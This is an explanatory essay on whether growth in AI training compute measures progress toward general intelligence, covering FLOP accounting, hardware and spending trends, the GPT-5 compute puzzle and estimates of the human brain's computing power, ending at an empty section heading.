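# Whether Compute Growth Measures Progress Toward General Machine Intelligence

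## What compute is and what would make it a measure of intelligence

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that a computer performs, or can perform, on a task. In artificial intelligence, the word usually refers to the calculations needed to produce and run large models. The amount of compute used this way has grown exponentially for more than a decade, and many forecasters treat that growth as a measure of progress toward general machine intelligence. If a machine needs a certain amount of compute to match a human mind, and the available amount keeps doubling, then a graph of compute over time seems to show how much progress the field has made and how much remains.

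The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But compute could be very important to AI and still be a poor measure of it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined the Act's presumption in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They called compute the best proxy available before a model goes into use, but granted that its link to capability is imperfect and shifting.

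### Operations, parameters and tokens

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's format for fractions. The number of FLOP in a computation measures its total work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed.

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next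 token more probable. This process repeats across the whole body of text.

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into this adjusting of parameters. A short rule estimates it:

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass then calculates how the error depends on the network's intermediate values, so that the correction can reach the earlier layers, and how it depends on the parameters themselves. Each of these calculations takes two more operations per parameter. *TESSERA v2* (2026) gives the same sum of 2 + 2 + 2 for models of Earth-observation data, since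 the count follows from matrix multiplication and isn't specific to language.

Meta's Llama 3 family of models is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters times 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need roughly 1,200 years to do this, so developers spread such runs over thousands of chips.

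The rule is approximate because it ignores, among other things, the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations of three older Llama 2 models component by component and got totals 12, 13 and 20 percent above the rule's estimates. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing quantities that differ by factors of thousands.

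Counting compute takes more care with newer designs and training methods. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters as N. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training procedure reinforces the ones that score well, takes more operations per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate an answer, another to compute how probable that answer is under a reference model, and then the usual training compute. The total is about ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

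Running a trained model takes only the forward pass, so inference compute is about two operations per parameter for each token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives this in detail. For the largest Llama 3, that is about 810 billion operations per token. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes out 50,000 tokens of reasoning, inference compute rises about a hundredfold while training compute stays the same. A system's compute use therefore has two measures, training compute and inference compute, which can change independently.

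### Loss and benchmarks

Compute is an input to training. Researchers judge the resulting model in two main ways, and the more basic is its loss, or average prediction error. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse the sign, and average the results. A probability of one quarter contributes 1.39, and a probability of one contributes zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of about 10.8. Lower loss is better, but the scale means little in everyday terms and depends on how the text was split into tokens.

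Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, come closer to what people mean by ability, but their points are not units of intelligence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3 percent. All three trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so their training compute grew roughly in proportion to their size. The nearly ninefold increase from 8 to 70 billion parameters came with a gain of 14 points, while the nearly sixfold increase from 70 to 405 billion came with a gain of less than 4. Some of that flattening probably comes from the ceiling at 100 percent, and some from Meta's use of the largest model to improve the smaller ones after their main training.

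### What people mean by general intelligence

Whether compute tracks intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) argued that without a precise definition, the search for generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. They took their candidate definition from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. These definitions shared the idea of an individual that acts in surroundings it does not fully know and does better or worse at reaching some goal. Legg and Hutter summarized this by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes in signals and acts on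 them, whether a person, an insect or a program.

They then turned the sentence into a formula:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**, summed over every environment μ in the set E

The formula scores an agent in every computable environment and adds up the scores, giving simpler environments more weight. Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of agent π. E contains every environment that a computer program could describe, each with its own rewards, which total at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's counts for 1/1,024 as much.

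Legg and Hutter weighted the environments because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, and because they wanted the measure to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits what one has seen.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it plays chess superbly but can do nothing else. They rank it below a trivial learning program that needs very little computing power. The program keeps a table of which actions have worked well after which observations, takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise.

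Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources such as operations, energy and memory out of the formula. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They considered intelligence per unit of compute a worthwhile goal for engineers but a separate quantity. The measure does take account of how quickly an agent learns from past data. Under this definition, compute is not part of intelligence. Intelligence may require compute, but how much a given level requires has to be established from evidence.

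Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating it by generating random environments, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. They also admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the reference computer used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weighting. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for favouring simple ones. Without the razor, the weights need some other justification, and different weights can change which agent scores highest.

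Most public discussion of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, uses a simpler measure than a formal score and compares machines with people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses the term for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Legg and Hutter are co-authors, and their score now serves as theoretical backing for that informal description. But the human standard moves, because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. And since current models already surpass people at many tasks while falling short at others, the first system to qualify as AGI would be far above human level in much of what it did.

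Other definitions take resources into account. Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By Kurzweil's standard, a system that needs ten times as much compute as another to reach the same goals is less intelligent, and using more compute without getting better results would count as a decline in intelligence.

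### Cause, correlate and measure

Burning fuel warms a house, so fuel is a cause of warmth. In a street of similar houses, the ones that burn more fuel may also be warmer, which would make fuel a correlate of warmth. But insulation, sunshine and the quality of the boiler also affect the temperature, so measuring it takes a thermometer, not a fuel bill.

Compute could cause progress, correlate with it, or measure it. It causes progress if results improve when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else. It correlates with progress if the two tend to rise together, which could also happen because rich laboratories buy more chips and hire better researchers at the same time. The claim that compute measures progress is much stronger, since it means that one can tell from the compute alone how much more intelligent machines have become.

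Genewein and colleagues accept the causal claim with qualifications. Algorithms exist that approach the theoretical maximum of Legg and Hutter's score and provably improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute to make linear gains. Giving a blind search more compute fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess, and progress has come from searching more cleverly. The gain from added compute therefore depends on how the developer uses it.

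To serve as a measure, compute would have to meet three requirements:

- It must be observable.
- A given change in it, say a doubling, must mean the same change in intelligence in every system and at every date.
- It must not miss changes in intelligence that come from other sources.

The sections that follow test compute against these requirements.

Compute's greatest strength as a measure seems to be that it can be observed. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and that outsiders can check it from hardware use without seeing the model's inner details. But of the several companies that had released specialised reasoning models when they wrote, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had described its training methods and division of compute in any detail. It has also become less clear what to include in the total. Erben and colleagues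 estimated that supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, took only about 1 percent as much compute as the main training of the largest Llama 3. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute after the main training.

A constant meaning is harder to secure, as three models from Google and DeepMind illustrate. The figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022):

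| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ |

The totals lie within about 3 percent of each other. Yet Chinchilla, the smallest of the three, outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little text for their size. Genewein and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the split between parameters and data matters. The compute needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve, so the models that reach a fixed legal threshold become more capable over time. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators to use thresholds to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time, not to track a set level of capability. Compute can serve the first purpose if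 it correlates well with capability.

Capability can also change for reasons other than compute growth. Erben and colleagues report that a model with 1.3 billion parameters initially solved 45 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data, generated by other AI models, raised its score to 68 percent using about 2 percent of the original training compute. The improvement would be invisible on a chart of training compute. However, it was an improvement on one test, and small models like this still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

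## What has been doubling

People now use "Moore's law" loosely for almost any exponential growth in computing, but it began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components per integrated circuit had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. His law is about the number of transistors, the microscopic switches on a chip. It doesn't cover how fast the chip is, how much that speed costs or how many chips people buy. These grow at different rates, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than all of them.

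A growth rate can be given as a yearly factor g or as a doubling time T in years. The two are related by

**T = ln 2 / ln g**

Moore's two-year doubling time corresponds to growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Growth by a factor of 5 a year gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies a quantity by 32 and the second by nearly 10 million.

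### From transistors to training runs

Most of the current rates below come from *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures the speed of individual chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures the largest clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work as one machine.

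| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4× | 2 years | Moore's 1975 forecast | Moore |
| Peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips | 1.6× | 1.4 years | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Speed of the leading AI clusters | 2.5× | 9 months | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
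| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

AI chips have sped up faster than Moore's law, even though transistor progress across the industry has been slower than Moore's law since about 2010. Specialisation helps to explain this. Del Sozzo and colleagues compiled the specifications of 102 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. In 2016 Nvidia gave its GPUs hardware for 16-bit numbers, and a year later it added circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Together, these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data)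 grew more slowly, doubling only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

Price-performance has grown unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The average of 49 percent a year therefore has a wide margin of error, from 36 to 66 percent. But a longer comparison gives about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers first received in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but is about 200 times as powerful. Its price-performance is therefore about 37 times as high, a gain of just under 50 percent a year.

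Clusters grow faster than chips because their owners also buy more chips each time. Pilz and colleagues studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI clusters when they opened. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so total cluster speed grew by a factor of roughly 2.5. Hardware cost and power needs each nearly doubled every year. Since then, the largest sites have grown faster. In September 2024, the largest data centre was equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

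### How much of the growth is bought

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × length of the run**

Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor in training compute has grown since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, grew by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. Measured training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year over the same period. If utilisation is left out and the growth is divided on a logarithmic scale, so that the parts add up, more chips account for about 40 percent of it, longer runs for a third and faster chips for slightly more than a quarter.

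The division is even more lopsided when measured in money. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. If compute grows 5 times a year, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before, which is close to the separate estimate for chip prices. Over five years at these rates, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3,100. Spending would contribute a factor of 525, and better value for money a factor of 6. Longer runs count as spending here because they occupy the same chips for more time.

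The exact split is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate in which training costs grew by a factor of only 2.4 a year. Even at that rate, spending would account for about three fifths of the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, so growth in compute largely reflects growth in investment.

Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for larger clusters, companies use the clusters to build more capable systems, and those systems attract users and further investment. Some of the correlation between compute and progress must therefore exist because successful models lead companies to buy more chips.

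Compute growth that depends on spending also has limits that have little to do with intelligence. Epoch AI puts the cost of training xAI's model Grok 4, released in 2025, at around $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5 times a year for five more years, one run would cost about $260 billion. Epoch AI also argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to roughly 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

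### Peak speeds, number formats and missing figures

The speeds in these series are mostly the maximum speeds that manufacturers advertise. Training runs don't reach them, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. To compare clusters with training runs, Pilz and colleagues assume that a run achieves 40 percent of the advertised maximum. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model.

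A constant gap between a chip's raw speed and its useful performance would not distort a growth rate, but the gap varies with the chip and the job. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, yet Pilz and colleagues note that its fast memory lets it run trained models about as well on some workloads. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in one recent year, the capacity of AI chips to run agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6, while their computing capacity, the usual measure, grew by a factor of 2.6.

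The operation itself has also changed. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision but speeds up arithmetic, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and now seems to be moving to 8-bit ones. A chart that follows the fastest available format will therefore double when a new chip adds 8-bit support, even if the chip does 16-bit arithmetic no faster than its predecessor. "Huang's law", a claim about how fast Nvidia's chips improve, named after the company's chief executive, mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

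There are ways around this problem, but none is neutral. Pilz and colleagues use only 16-bit speed and accept that they miss real gains from lower precision. For price-performance, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by their width in bits, so two 8-bit operations count as much as one 16-bit operation. Estimates of training compute usually make no such correction, so an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation each count as one FLOP. The choice of format can even reverse the trend on the newest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed, which matters for much scientific computing, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

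The leading companies don't publish the training compute of their closed models, so there is often no figure for the newest ones. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By September, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its capabilities index, but neither model's training compute had been published. A regulator with access to the company might find the actual figure. Outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, spending and the length of runs, and their estimates are weakest for the models that a measure of current progress would need.

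### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that another such step would have taken GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the model before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet at its release in August 2025, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

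Epoch AI's explanation starts with the two stages of training. Pre-training, the main stage, teaches the model to predict text. Post-training shapes how the model answers and solves problems, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more compute effectively in post-training, which produced the "reasoning models" that work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

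Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same level, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

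This explains how OpenAI could have saved compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get an even better one. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training requires well-designed training tasks and many experiments, which take longer and cost more on large models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI probably scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. This is all inferred from outside the company, but it fits a wider pattern in which the models with the most training compute no longer had the best results. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than 3 times its training compute. If compute had grown 5 times a year, the largest runs would have grown about 56-fold over that period.

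The comparison covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also found that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. It is also unclear where one model's training ends. If a large model generates training material for a smaller one, part of the large model's training compute arguably belongs in the smaller model's total. A model's training total also leaves out inference compute.

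Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing so quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon make up a large share of total training compute. Further growth would then require larger training budgets again, and the next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, but the prediction is hard to check without a published figure for its training compute.

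### When faster growth is bad news

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest machine-learning projects was doubling about every three months, or growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI presented this as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the time, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used it to argue that AGI might be near. Garfinkel's guest post *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, which he revised in 2019, showed that the same numbers could support the opposite conclusion.

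He treats the progress already observed as fixed, so if compute grew faster than people thought, each doubling must have produced less progress than they thought. Suppose a measure of ability rose 10 points in five years. Each doubling brought 2 points if compute doubled once a year, but only half a point if it doubled four times a year. Very fast growth is also harder to sustain. Once it slows to one doubling a year, the expected gain is 2 points a year under the first estimate but only half a point under the second.

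Garfinkel considered this close to the default reading because people reason this way in other fields. When spending on drug research grows exponentially but the number of new drugs doesn't, people don't take the spending as a sign that many cures are coming soon.

I think the arithmetic is sound, but the forecast also depends on the assumptions that compute is a main driver of progress, which Garfinkel takes from OpenAI's post, and that the returns to compute stay the same.

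If better methods produced much of the progress, each increase in compute contributed even less, but a slowdown in compute growth would also slow progress less.

Growth did slow, as Garfinkel expected, but only from doubling about every three months to doubling every 5.2 months. Even that comparison may exaggerate the slowdown. Epoch AI excludes two versions of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo from its own series because they used so much compute, mostly on simulated games, that including them makes earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. OpenAI's analysis came soon after both versions, so they may have inflated its estimate of growth.

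A sharper slowdown may still come. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the total computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold. Companies can grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

However, progress has not slowed, at least on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Part of this rise came while the leading models' training compute was growing unusually slowly. Progress per doubling of training compute evidently increased, which Garfinkel's forecast did not allow for. This is evidence against his pessimism and equally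 against using compute growth to measure progress, since a doubling produced different amounts of progress at different times.

Garfinkel allowed that faster growth could be good news in one way. If a machine needs some fixed amount of compute to do what a human brain does, faster growth means reaching that threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. This argument requires an estimate of the threshold that doesn't depend on recent returns to compute, a reason to think that growth will last until the threshold is reached, and a reason to think that enough compute would quickly lead to systems able to do much of what people do. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three convincing at once.

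## Converting a brain into operations per second

Most attempts to estimate the threshold in Garfinkel's argument start from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Neurons don't run instructions or multiply floating-point numbers, so every estimate needs a rule for converting neural activity into computer operations. Different rules give answers that differ by a factor of thousands.

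### Moravec's retina calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, derived his conversion rule from robot vision. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory.

He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million fibres leave it for the rest of the brain. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, and the retina as a whole seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.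 That gives

**100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS**

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

**1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS**

Moravec's estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 1,000 for each of its 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. By the same conversion, a housefly with 100,000 neurons needs 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS).

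The first half of the calculation is based on working programs, but the second half assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec's figures give a neuron in the retina only 10 instructions per second, so scaling by volume assigns the average brain neuron 100 times as much work. The volume ratio is also imprecise. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a retina of exactly that size would fit into the brain only 30,000 times.

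Moravec supported the result with a second calculation, based on memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers throughout history have had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a machine with that much memory would typically run at 100 million MIPS. This agreement supports the result less than it appears to, because Moravec simply assumed the one byte per synapse and explained the ratio in computers by customers' preference for machines that can run through their memory in about a second.

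### Volume, neurons or spikes

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimised and repetitive, and has to be flat to do its job. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space.

Sandberg thought neuron counts were a better basis for comparison than volume. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. The neuron ratio is smaller than the volume ratio, so it gives a lower estimate, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

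He also made a separate estimate from spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send each other:

1. The cortex has about 30 billion neurons in columns of about 100, which makes roughly 10⁸ columns.
2. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are about 10¹⁴ links.
3. At 100 spikes a second, the links carry 10¹⁶ spikes a second.
4. If a computer needs one instruction to handle each spike, it must run at 10 billion MIPS.

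This is 100 times Moravec's estimate, and at least 1,000 times what Sandberg's own neuron ratio implies.

Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a comparable program for one. But he defended scaling by volume, arguing that two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour whichever arrangement computes more in a given space. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He saw no reason to count spikes, because a computer has to reproduce the result of the brain's activity, "not the fuss in doing it".

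This is a good argument against counting neurons, but it doesn't establish that the retina and cortex are equally efficient. Moravec accepted that the error could go either way. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, the retina may have evolved to compute more densely than average brain tissue. But tissue that doesn't need to be transparent may have allowed better designs. Settling the question would take a program that does the work of a known piece of cortex, which Moravec didn't have.

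### Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's estimates

According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Ray Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Multiplying 100 trillion synapses by 200 signals a second gives the same number. But 200 spikes a second is about the maximum for a typical neuron, and most neurons fire far less often. At an average of one spike a second, the same number of synapses gives 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is Moravec's figure and 200 times smaller than Kurzweil's.

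The most thorough attempt is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method asks how much compute it would take to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.
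- The functional method is Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some newer models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers than Moravec's.
- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts or so could pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation costs the brain at least one erasure, it can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument airtight.
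- The communication method works from how much information passes between parts of the brain. He only sketched it.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He cautioned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers.

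| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's neuron ratio | Vision instructions, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Moravec | Vision instructions, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg's spike count | Spikes between columns of the cortex | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | Operations of the whole brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | FLOP needed to model the brain's workings | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

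Because computing power grows exponentially, such gaps damage a forecast less than their size suggests, but they still matter. A factor of 10,000, the width of Carlsmith's range, is about 13 doublings. Those would take 13 years at the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s, and about 23 years at the recent rate for AI chips, whose performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

Carlsmith's numbers also mean something different from Moravec's. Carlsmith asked how much computing power would suffice to match the brain given the right software, which might be very hard to create. He assumed that the computer had enough memory and could move data fast enough. He didn't claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the brain's true speed or the minimum needed to match it.

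### From the brain's speed to a date

A machine fast enough to run a mind still needs software that implements one, and training a model takes far more compute than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP it used to label one picture.

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as proof that some amount of compute can "train" a general intelligence. Since it isn't obvious which of the brain's computations count as training, she used six hypotheses, or "biological anchors".

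The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a human brain performs while it matures. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the number of operations all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, which Cotra put at about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another anchor is based on a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

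The other three, which together received 65 percent of the weight according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, imagine a neural network that runs at roughly the speed of a brain. They estimate its training compute as

**FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per training example × number of examples**

The three anchors differ in the middle term, the horizon length. A model that predicts the next word can learn from each example almost at once, while a model learning to run a company might have to act for months before its results could be judged.

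The horizon, meaning how much thinking each training update takes, affects the total more than the brain's exact speed does. According to Yudkowsky, the report uses a network running at 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ training updates. If each update takes one second of thinking, the total is 10²⁹ FLOP. An hour per update raises it to 3.6 × 10³², and a year to about 3 × 10³⁶. Going from a second to a year therefore multiplies the total by about 30 million, while Carlsmith's whole range for the brain's speed spans a factor of 10,000.

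Cotra then projected three trends: how much developers would spend, how much compute a dollar would buy and how much improved methods would reduce the compute needed. From these, she estimated the chance that somebody could afford the training run by a given year. The essay *Biological Anchors* lists her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

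Training the largest Llama 3 model partly tested the lowest anchor. It took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 40 times the lifetime figure above, and produced a useful language model but not a general intelligence. Either the brain runs faster than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or, more likely, it learns more from each operation than such a model does.

### The 20-watt objection

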